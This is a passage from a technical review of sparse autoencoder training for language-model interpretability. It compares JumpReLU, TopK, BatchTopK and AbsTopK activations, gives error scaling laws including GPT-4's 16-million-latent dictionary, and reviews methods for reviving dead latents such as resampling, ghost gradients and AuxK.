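The other repairs have the same side effect to varying degrees. JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, though these make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain why a penalty on L0 allows this. The average L0 is the sum of the latents' frequencies, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. If the frequent latent reduces the error more, training keeps it.

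Adding a loss term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency removed most of the very frequent latents from a JumpReLU SAE and increased the error only slightly. It is unclear whether this is an improvement. The frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret, and the new term may split each one into several rarer latents that are just as obscure.

By June 2024, Anthropic was less worried about frequent latents, after comparing Gated and TopK SAEs with ordinary ones. The Gated SAE had 4,998 latents that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, against 360 for an ordinary SAE with almost the same L0. However, a blind rating of 100 latents showed no clear difference in quality between the methods. The most frequent latents of a TopK SAE were mostly uninterpretable when k was 100, but they looked acceptable when k was 20.

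Anthropic concluded that reducing shrinkage often produces latents that activate frequently, and that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in large dictionaries with few active latents. It inferred this from other methods, and the update does not report new tanh runs.

### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

Seven months later, Anthropic published a recipe that combines the tanh penalty with JumpReLU. The encoder learns the logarithm t_i of each threshold, which keeps the threshold itself positive:

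$$u = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > e^{t_i} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2\big) + \mathcal{L}_P,$$

where the last term is a small penalty on silent latents that helps to keep them from dying. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction closes the scale loophole, as in the L1 version. For the thresholds, the artificial slope is

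$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial t_i} = \begin{cases} -e^{t_i}/\varepsilon & \text{if } \lvert u_i - e^{t_i} \rvert < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Anthropic uses c = 4 and ε = 2, with inputs scaled to an average length of √d. Each t_i starts at 0.1, which gives a threshold of about 1.1. λ_S rises linearly from zero over all of training, and 20 is a reasonable default for its final value. Anthropic's L1 recipe had reached the full penalty after 5% of training.

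With these settings the tanh term is almost a count of active latents. If a decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 1.1 already receives 99.97% of the maximum penalty. The remaining slope would lower that activation by only about 0.02, whereas an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 20 would subtract 10. The main difference from *Jumping Ahead* is that Anthropic lets the gradient from the artificial slope reach all the SAE's parameters, not only the thresholds. Anthropic offers the recipe as a starting point for other groups and says it has not extensively tested the individual choices.

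## The TopK activation: fixing the number of active latents

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage, but they still have a sparsity coefficient to tune, and the number of active latents is known only after training. A TopK SAE replaces the coefficient with k, the number of latents it keeps on each token. The activation function limits L0, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. Makhzani and Frey introduced the method in 2013 for small images, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024.

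### The algorithm

In a training step on one activation vector x, the encoder first computes all m pre-activations. The SAE then finds the k largest, applies a ReLU to them and sets the other m − k to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents, plus its bias. The basic loss is just the squared reconstruction error, but most recipes add a small auxiliary term to revive dead latents.

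```
u     = W_enc @ (x - b_dec) + b_enc    # m scores
S     = indices of the k largest entries of u
z     = zeros(m)
z[S]  = relu(u[S])                     # every other latent stays at 0
x_hat = W_dec @ z + b_dec
loss  = sum((x - x_hat)**2)
# update the weights, treating S as a constant
```

The ReLU matters only when one of the k highest scores is negative. Gao and colleagues found that this almost never happens for reasonable values of k, and that training curves with and without the ReLU are indistinguishable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the kth highest score often becomes negative as k grows. They trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 latents on GPT-2, with k up to 128. When the kth score is negative, k is only an upper limit on the number of active latents.

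With TopK, the encoder bias and unit-length decoder directions become optional. Gao and colleagues omit the bias from their formula. In their tests, including it made no difference to the final error, though training converged slightly faster. Without the bias, a TopK encoder is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents pass. The decoder directions don't need unit length because there is no sparsity penalty that rescaling could reduce, but Gao and colleagues kept them at unit length because this lowered the error slightly.

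### Where the gradient flows

For a latent in S with a positive score, the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = -2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}),$$

and for every other latent it is zero. Multiplying by x − b_dec gives the gradient for the latent's encoder row. The formula is the one for an L1 SAE without the λ. Training therefore settles where the error along d_i averages zero over the tokens that activate the latent, whereas the L1 penalty leaves an average error of λ/2.

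No gradient passes through the choice of S, so the gradient doesn't show whether replacing one selected latent with another would reduce the loss. A small change in the scores usually leaves S unchanged, and the derivative is exact until a selected latent and an unselected one swap places, when the loss jumps. JumpReLU training uses an artificial slope to estimate the effect of moving a latent across its threshold, but TopK training has no equivalent. S improves only indirectly, as updates to the selected latents change their scores and therefore their ranks.

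### k = 1 and k = 2 in the worked example

This example reuses the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), with encoder rows equal to the decoder directions and no biases. The input (3, 4), which equals 5c, has scores of 3 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c.

| Activation | Latents kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 1 | c | (3, 4) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | b and c | (3, 8) | 16 |
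| ReLU | a, b and c | (6, 8) | 25 |

With k = 1, this encoder is exact whenever only one of the three features is present, whatever its strength. For instance, when feature a is present with strength 3, the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, and TopK keeps only latent a. A ReLU encoder with the same rows cannot do this, because it would have to remove the interference with a fixed threshold, and the interference grows with the feature's strength. TopK keeps the largest score, and the order of the scores does not depend on strength.

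With k = 2, the second slot goes to latent b, which is active only because its direction overlaps with c. The error x − x̂ is (0, −4), so the derivatives of the squared error are 8 for b's score and 6.4 for c's. One gradient step on the encoder with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers b's score from 4 to 2 and c's from 5 to 3.4. Latent a was not in S, so it received no gradient and its score is still 3, which is now high enough to replace b. The squared error falls from 16 to 5.8, but a, like b before it, is active only because its direction overlaps with c.

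For latent c alone to reconstruct 5c with k = 2, training has to lower the scores of both a and b to zero or below while c keeps its value of 5. The rows (1, −0.75) for a and (−4/3, 1) for b, which tilt away from c, do this at every strength of feature c. The second slot then holds a zero, which doesn't affect the reconstruction. But on an input containing only feature a, latent c still has a positive score and fills the spare slot. With k = 2, no encoder without biases can make each of the three features activate only its own latent. Training could bring the error to zero by keeping latent c inactive and writing 5c as 3a + 4b, but then no latent would represent feature c. For data with one feature at a time, k = 1 is the right choice.

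Makhzani and Frey describe TopK training as an approximation to an older algorithm that picks k directions and then solves exactly for their best weights. Here, the exact solution gives b a weight of 0 and c a weight of 5. Solving for the weights on every input takes a lot of computation, so a TopK SAE takes one gradient step towards the solution and relies on the encoder to learn the rest.

They also give a condition under which the top k scores pick the right latents. Suppose that x is a sum of k unit-length decoder directions with positive weights between z_min and z_max, that the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, and that no two directions have an inner product above μ in absolute value. Interference can lower the score of a correct latent to z_min − kμz_max at worst, and raise the score of a wrong one to kμz_max at most. The correct latents therefore rank highest if

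$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}}.$$

Residual-stream dictionaries can't meet this condition. With k = 64 and equal weights, μ would have to be below 0.008, but by the Welch bound, some pair among 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions must have an inner product of at least 0.013. The condition covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up, and in practice much of it cancels. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an overcomplete dictionary selects the right latents, because several different sets may be able to rebuild x. Makhzani and Frey therefore go too far when they reason that a dictionary with almost no reconstruction error must be good enough for the selection to succeed.

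### The same budget for every token

Fixing k treats every token as having about the same number of features. TopK therefore activates unnecessary latents for tokens with fewer than k features and omits useful ones for tokens with more. Gao and colleagues list this first among their method's limitations, calling it "likely suboptimal" and saying that the constraint should ideally apply to the average L0.

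Gao and colleagues found signs of the mismatch in their GPT-2 results. Later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream carries more features with more context. In every dictionary they examined, the two most frequently active latents tracked position in the text, one rising and the other falling. Both seemed to be set to zero when their values were low, and Gao and colleagues suspect that other latents were taking their places in the top k.

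The cutoff can also make a latent unreliable. Huang and colleagues checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. Among rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, 64.5% stayed active with k = 32, 59.1% with k = 64 and 49.7% with k = 128. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Reconstruction error improved as k increased, so it did not reveal the problem.

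In the paraphrase, 94.1% of the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. A larger k moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores are closer together and a slight change in the input can reorder them. Some latents may disappear for good reason, since a latent for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase drops that word. Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs with an extra loss term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

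### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the average number of active latents instead. For a batch of B tokens, the SAE pools all B × m scores, keeps the kB largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss does not change. Here are two tokens with four latents each and k = 2:

| | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9, 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 9, 1 | 9 |
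| Token 2 | 8, 7, 6, 3 | 8, 7 | 8, 7, 6 |

Both methods keep four activations. If the decoder directions are at right angles to each other and the scores are the true strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores, which is about 45 for TopK and 10 for BatchTopK.

During training, then, whether a latent is active on one token depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. That would be unacceptable when analysing a single text, so after training a fixed threshold takes over:

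$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\text{smallest positive activation in the batch}\big].$$

The result is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this scheme for all its SAEs, applying a ReLU to the scores before pooling them.

Doubling one token's activation vector doubles its latents' scores, apart from the biases. Under TopK this doesn't change the ranking, but BatchTopK pools scores across the batch, so the token can gain active latents while other tokens lose them. How researchers scale the activations therefore affects how a BatchTopK SAE distributes active latents among tokens.

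Bussmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a billion tokens at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. At the same average L0, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and degraded their predictions less. On GPT-2 small, it also beat JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but degraded the model's predictions less only at k = 16.

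The SAEs activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest active latents included the marker for the beginning of a text, which is always the same and so carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly, but they expected it to be similar to TopK's because the architectures are so alike.

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the widely used SAELens library, now labels plain TopK a legacy architecture and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Newer methods determine the number of active latents from each input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) does so with sparsemax, a function whose output has a variable number of nonzero entries. *SoftSAE* (2026) makes the selection of latents differentiable, so that the number selected can be learned. In that study, this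 number rose with the complexity of the text or image, but training took more compute and the switch from soft to hard selection needed careful handling.

### AbsTopK and negative activations

TopK ranks scores by their signed value, so a strongly negative score does not activate a latent. In the worked example, the input (−3, −4) has scores of −3, −4 and −5. With k = 1, TopK selects latent a, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the reconstruction is zero. To represent this input, the dictionary would need another latent pointing along −c.

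Zhu and colleagues propose selecting by absolute value and keeping the sign:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } \lvert u_i \rvert \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

AbsTopK keeps −5 on latent c, so the reconstruction is exactly (−3, −4). Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts have two opposite sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and that an SAE without negative activations must either split each such concept between two latents or lose one side. They show an AbsTopK latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

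On GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. Zhu and colleagues also steered models with single latents to make them safer. They measured safety with HarmBench (a set of harmful requests) and general knowledge with MMLU (a multiple-choice exam). At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the knowledge score from 77.3 to 75.9. With TopK, the scores were 78.2 for safety and 75.2 for knowledge.

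Part of the gain in reconstruction may come from a larger effective dictionary. An AbsTopK SAE with m latents computes the same function as a TopK SAE with 2m latents in which each encoder row and decoder direction has an exact opposite. At equal m, AbsTopK therefore has twice as many directions available. The comparison with JumpReLU is also weak, because Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

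It's also unclear how many features have two sides. In the online discussion of Gao and colleagues' paper, one participant pictured features in superposition as rays packed around a central point. The direction opposite a feature would then have no particular connection with it, and a signed latent could join two unrelated features. Gao and colleagues found pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions among the most active ones in their GPT-2 dictionaries, but the less active latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. They suspect it cancelled spurious activations of the other, which would make it a result of failed optimisation rather than half of a two-sided concept.

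### Changing k after training

Because k appears only in the activation function, an SAE trained with one value of k can be run with another, k′. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether TopK gives a progressive code, in which each additional latent, taken in decreasing order of activation, brings the reconstruction closer to x. If so, researchers could train one SAE and choose the number of latents later, which would help because, as one of the team wrote in the online discussion, nobody really knows how to set k.

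The code was progressive only up to about the k used in training. The error kept falling for slightly larger values of k′ and then rose substantially. (Makhzani and Frey had likewise found that keeping slightly more than k units helped when classifying images.) Gao and colleagues call the increase in error a kind of overfitting to k. The same problem occurs in the worked example. With k = 1, the encoder is perfect on single features, so training doesn't correct the scores of 3 and 4 on latents a and b. Raising k′ to 2 and then 3 adds those scores to the reconstruction, and the squared error rises from 0 to 16 and then to 25.

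Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction with more latents to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

With k = 32, the SAE reconstructs each vector once from its top 32 latents and once from its top 128, and the loss gives the second error one eighth the weight of the first. The latents ranked 33rd to 128th therefore receive gradients and are trained to reduce the second error. This was enough to make the code progressive over the whole range of k′, but it slightly increased the error at k.

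Gao and colleagues also tried replacing TopK after training with a fixed threshold shared by all latents, so that L0 could vary between tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the threshold did as well as TopK when it left fewer than k latents active on average, and worse when it left more. For SAEs trained with Multi-TopK, the two performed nearly the same in both cases. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the switch at the sparsity used in training, 64 active latents. A TopK SAE's explained variance fell from 0.858 to 0.851, while a BatchTopK SAE's rose by 0.001.

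Balagansky and colleagues extend Multi-TopK to every budget up to a maximum K. Their loss is the average error over reconstructions from the top 1, 2, 3 and so on up to K latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2.$$

This adds little computation, because each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more direction. Using only every eighth term worked equally well. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE with 65,536 latents and K = 128 matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with k = 32, 64 and 128. BatchTopK did better when the number of active latents was well above 128.

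The same experiments show a drawback of lowering k′ that Gao and colleagues' tests do not reveal. A TopK SAE trained with k = 128 can still reconstruct its input from its top 32 latents, but less accurately than an SAE trained with k = 32. Many of its latents rarely rank in the top 32, so they almost never activate when k′ = 32. The SAE trained on all budgets kept far more of its latents in use. Its latents also had almost the same automated interpretability score at 32 and 128 active latents, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with k = 128 scored lower than those trained with k = 32.

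A ReLU SAE trained with a weak L1 penalty can reconstruct its input better than one trained with a strong penalty, even after a cutoff sets its smaller activations to zero, because the weak penalty shrinks the remaining activations less. Suppose a token contains two features at right angles, with strengths 5 and 1.5, and we want only one active latent. With λ = 4, the penalty removes the weaker feature but also lowers the stronger one to 3, for a squared error of 6.25. With λ = 0.5, the activations are 4.75 and 1.25, and keeping only the larger gives an error of about 2.3. Gao and colleagues tested both TopK and a fixed threshold as the cutoff.

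### How error depends on the number of latents and k

With L0 fixed by hand, Gao and colleagues could measure how the error depends on dictionary size without sparsity changing at the same time. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 until the error stopped improving and fitted this formula for the normalised error, where m is the number of latents and log is the natural logarithm:

$$L(m, k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_m \log m + \gamma \log k \log m\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \log k\big).$$

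The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_m = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula is easier to read as two power laws:

$$L(m, k) = 0.61\, k^{0.26}\, m^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \log k)} + 0.27\, k^{-0.085}.$$

Adding latents can remove only the first term. Its exponent on m contains log k and falls from −0.16 at k = 32 to −0.22 at k = 128, so extra latents help more when k is larger. The factor k^0.26 alone would make the error grow with k, but for dictionaries of realistic size the more negative exponent on m outweighs it.

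The second term is a floor that does not depend on m. These are the values the formula gives for two dictionary sizes:

| m | k | Removable part | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Going from 32 to 128 active latents lowers the error about as much as having eight times as many latents in total.

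The floor puzzled Gao and colleagues, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. Even with k = 1, infinitely many latents could cover the space so densely that every vector matched one of them, although such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the subject model. They suspect that part of each activation vector is close to unstructured noise, which a dictionary captures extremely slowly as it grows. SAEs trained on random 768-dimensional vectors support this, improving with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. A loss component that shrinks this slowly looks constant over the range they could test. The formula holds only when k is much smaller than d, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

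Bigger dictionaries also need more data. The number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as m^0.65. The cost per token is about proportional to m, so doubling the number of latents roughly triples the compute. For runs that stop before convergence and simply aim for the lowest error on a given compute budget, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084},$$

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09. Larger subject models made the problem harder. At k = 32, they needed more latents to reach the same error, and each increase in the number of latents helped less.

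### The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4

The largest SAE in the study had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. At this size, the weights had to be split into 512 pieces across many processors, which exchanged their highest scores on each token to find the overall top k. TopK also reduces computation, because the decoder and all the gradients involve only the selected latents. In theory, skipping the other latents cuts training compute by up to a factor of six. Most of the remaining compute then goes to the encoder's forward pass, which must still calculate every score.

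Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end of training. The compute budget ran out before the SAE converged, so more training would have lowered its error, and Gao and colleagues could not include it among the SAEs used to fit the formula for L(m, k).

With this SAE in place, GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, but 10% of its pretraining compute would be enough to match the resulting loss. Both figures follow from the same increase in loss, though they seem hard to reconcile. In a made-up example, the intact model has a loss of 2.0, and setting the residual stream to zero raises it to 12.0. The second value is realistic for a model that has lost all information about the text, since guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.5. Recovering 98.2% of the gap of 10 leaves 0.18, so the loss with the SAE is 2.18.

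An increase of 0.18 is tiny next to 10, but it is large compared with what extra training achieves, because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute C grows. If loss is proportional to C^−0.037, for example, reducing it from 2.18 to 2.0 takes ten times as much compute. The 98.2% figure compares the SAE with a model that no longer works, whereas the 10% figure compares it with a working model from a smaller training run. The 10% figure is more informative for anyone who wants to explain what GPT-4 can do beyond what a model trained with much less compute can do.

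OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the work, that the SAE does not capture all of the model's behaviour. It estimated that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

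## Dead latents and how training revives them

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better only if its latents are in use. During training, some latents stop activating on any token and may never start again. Researchers usually call a latent dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in a TopK SAE trained without measures to prevent this.

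| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU and L1 | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU and L1 | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU and L1 | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-2 small, TopK, no countermeasures | 2 million | Up to 90% | As few as 0.2 million |
| GPT-4, TopK, two countermeasures | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

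The largest Claude dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Dead latents still use memory and compute because the encoder calculates every latent's score on every token. They also leave fewer directions for the reconstruction, and Gao and colleagues found substantially higher error when many latents had died.

With 300 of 34 million latents active per token, the average latent activates about 90 times in 10 million tokens, so the 10-million-token cutoff is long for a typical latent. But a latent for a very rare feature could stay inactive for that long, so some of the latents counted as dead may still work.

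### How a latent dies

With ReLU and an L1 penalty, a latent dies when its activations increase the penalty more than they reduce the reconstruction error. Whenever the remaining error along its decoder direction is less than λ/2, gradient descent lowers its bias and changes its encoder row to reduce the score. If this continues, the score eventually falls below zero on every input, and the latent stops learning. Anthropic describes this as the penalty killing latents before they learn a useful direction.

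Even without a sparsity penalty, a latent can die if a single large update pushes its score below zero on every input. This fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that more latents die when the learning rate is too high or the batches are too small. They also blame too many training steps and redundant data, such as too many tokens from one document.

With TopK, a latent dies when k others score higher on every token. Its score may still be positive, but only selected latents receive a gradient, so training can't adjust its weights to raise its rank. It can become active again only if the other latents' scores fall or a change in the shared decoder bias alters the ranking.

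### Resampling

The most direct remedy is to give dead latents new weights. Bricken and colleagues did this four times in a run of a million training steps:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have been silent for the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
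4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same vector as the encoder row, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for all the weights and biases that have changed.

The new latents therefore point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn. The encoder row's small norm keeps the new latent's activations weak at first, so the latent interferes little with the rest of the SAE.

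Resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents that were probably interpretable. It worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them random weights. But it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when resampling was too frequent.

Bricken and colleagues used MLP activations. On the residual stream, squaring the loss when choosing inputs for resampling could make outliers a serious problem. A first token's squared error can be 100 times another token's. When that error dominates the loss, the first token is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn. In 64-token passages, over 99% of the resampled latents would then point towards first tokens, unless the researchers filtered or rescaled the vectors.

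### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed a method that gives dead latents a gradient at every step. It first computes the leftover error r = x − x̂ as usual. It then runs the autoencoder again using only the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, with an exponential in place of the ReLU:

$$g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} \exp(u_i)\, d_i, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{\lVert r \rVert_2}{2\lVert g \rVert_2}\, g, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = s\,\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2.$$

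The method scales the dead latents' output to half the length of r and sets s so that the ghost loss is as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. It adds the ghost loss to the total loss and treats both scale factors as constants when computing gradients.

The exponential is needed because a dead ReLU latent has a negative score, where ReLU has no slope. The exponential has a positive value and a positive slope everywhere. Anthropic halves the length because an output shorter than its target tends to produce a gradient that raises the scores. But raising all the dead latents' scores together reduces the ghost loss only if the output r̂ points within 60° of the target r. At wider angles, the gradient can still turn the decoder directions towards the leftover error and raise the scores of latents that already match it.

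Ghost gradients often left no dead latents, and the resulting SAEs did at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubles the compute. Anthropic considered this worthwhile for very large dictionaries, where more than half the latents could die even with resampling. Using the same compute to train twice as many latents with resampling could therefore leave fewer live latents than using ghost gradients.

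The case for ghost gradients weakened within weeks. In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit had come from applying the extra loss to latents that were not dead. Ghost gradients helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones. By April, Anthropic no longer used either ghost gradients or resampling, because a better start to training left few dead latents to revive.

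### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

A better initialization sets W_enc to the transpose of W_dec, with the decoder directions chosen at random. Training then updates the two matrices separately. At first, each latent responds to inputs that contain its own decoder direction, so its output usually helps reconstruct them.

Suppose a latent's encoder row is (1, 0) and its decoder direction is (0, 1). On the input (3, 0), it activates at 3 and adds (0, 3) to the reconstruction, which raises the squared error from 9 to 18. If the row and direction were both (1, 0), the same activation would remove the whole error. Two independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, as in the first case. The latent's output is then nearly unrelated to the input, and the L1 penalty lowers its activation before its decoder direction can improve.

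Anthropic combined this initialisation with raising λ gradually over the first 5% of training. Less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and dictionaries with a few million latents trained without trouble. Templeton and colleagues used the same method a month later, but it was not enough for their two larger dictionaries, in which 35% and 65% of the latents died.

Anthropic had already suspected that the initialisation caused problems in very large dictionaries, because the initial reconstruction error grew with the number of latents. With random directions and zero biases, about half of all scores are positive, so a dictionary of 34 million latents starts with about 17 million active on each token. Their combined output can be far too large.

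### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues combined the transpose initialisation with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that works like ghost gradients but suits TopK. On each token, it takes the 512 dead latents with the highest scores and has them reconstruct the error that the main SAE leaves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2, \qquad r = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{r} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i d_i,$$

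where D is the set of those 512 latents. In practice the auxiliary error is also normalised for each token, because the size of r changes during training.

A dead latent only has to outrank other dead latents to receive a gradient. If it learns to reconstruct something that the live latents miss, its score rises until it enters the ordinary top k, where it no longer counts as dead and trains on the main loss. This works without an exponential as long as the highest scores among the dead latents are positive, which is plausible for latents that died by being outranked.

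AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because the encoder has already calculated the dead latents' scores. Results did not depend much on the choice of 512 latents or the weight of 1/32. At the largest scales, the extra loss very occasionally became NaN, and Gao and colleagues then set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell with either countermeasure. Transpose initialisation also substantially improved reconstruction in a smaller dictionary. Together, the two measures kept the share of dead latents at 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary. More training might have lowered it further, since that run stopped before convergence.

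The SAEs for GPT-4 (7% dead latents) and Claude 3 Sonnet (65%) differed in subject model, dictionary size and training recipe, so the gap shouldn't be attributed to TopK itself. Gao and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, trained with four rounds of resampling, had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

### Anthropic's penalty on silent latents

The methods above, apart from the initialisation, need a record of which latents are dead. In January 2025, Anthropic published a loss term that applies to every latent below its threshold, dead or not. It belongs to the JumpReLU recipe with the tanh penalty:

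$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - z_i\big)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The threshold of latent i is e^{t_i}. Anthropic's formula contains the latent activation z_i, but Anthropic calls the term the pre-act loss, which suggests that it means the pre-activation u_i. If the term uses u_i, it pushes a latent's pre-activation up on every token where the latent is inactive, however low the pre-activation is. An inactive latent's z_i is zero, so if the term used z_i instead, its gradient would not reach the encoder row or bias. The gradient could still lower the threshold, but the threshold is always positive, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token would stay dead.

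The coefficient is tiny because the penalty acts on nearly every token. If a latent with a unit-length decoder direction is active once in 100,000 tokens, the upward pushes on its score between two activations add up to about 0.3. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful against dead latents.

The recipe also changes the initial biases. Before training, Anthropic runs the encoder on a sample of the data and sets each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a fraction 10,000/m of the vectors, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active per token, whatever the size of the dictionary. With a million latents, each starts out active on 1% of tokens instead of about half. Anthropic thinks this matters for avoiding dead latents.

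### Latents that are almost dead

A dictionary can have few dead latents but many that hardly ever activate. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent in their one-layer model was active and often found two clusters. In one dictionary, latents in the more active cluster typically activated on about one token in 100,000, and those in the other on about one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more active cluster were interpretable, compared with almost none in the other, which they named the ultralow density cluster. More of these ultralow density latents died with longer training, so they were useless well before they met the definition of dead.

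Neel Nanda found no dead latents when replicating this work, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had nearly identical encoder rows, although their decoder directions were not nearly identical. On one input, 95% of them were active. The shared encoder direction appeared with other random seeds too. When Nanda trained an autoencoder that had to be orthogonal to this direction, the rare latents clustered around a new one.

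Anthropic later traced the shared direction to a few neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. After the decoder bias was subtracted, these neurons gave the encoder a nearly constant input, the vector c. When gradient descent lowers a latent's activation, it subtracts a multiple of the input, and therefore of c, from the latent's encoder row. This reduces the latent's score on every input, just as a lower bias would. Latents that never learn a useful decoder direction get this update whenever they are active, so their encoder rows all end up pointing along −c. Their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones, as expected if the latents had learned nothing.

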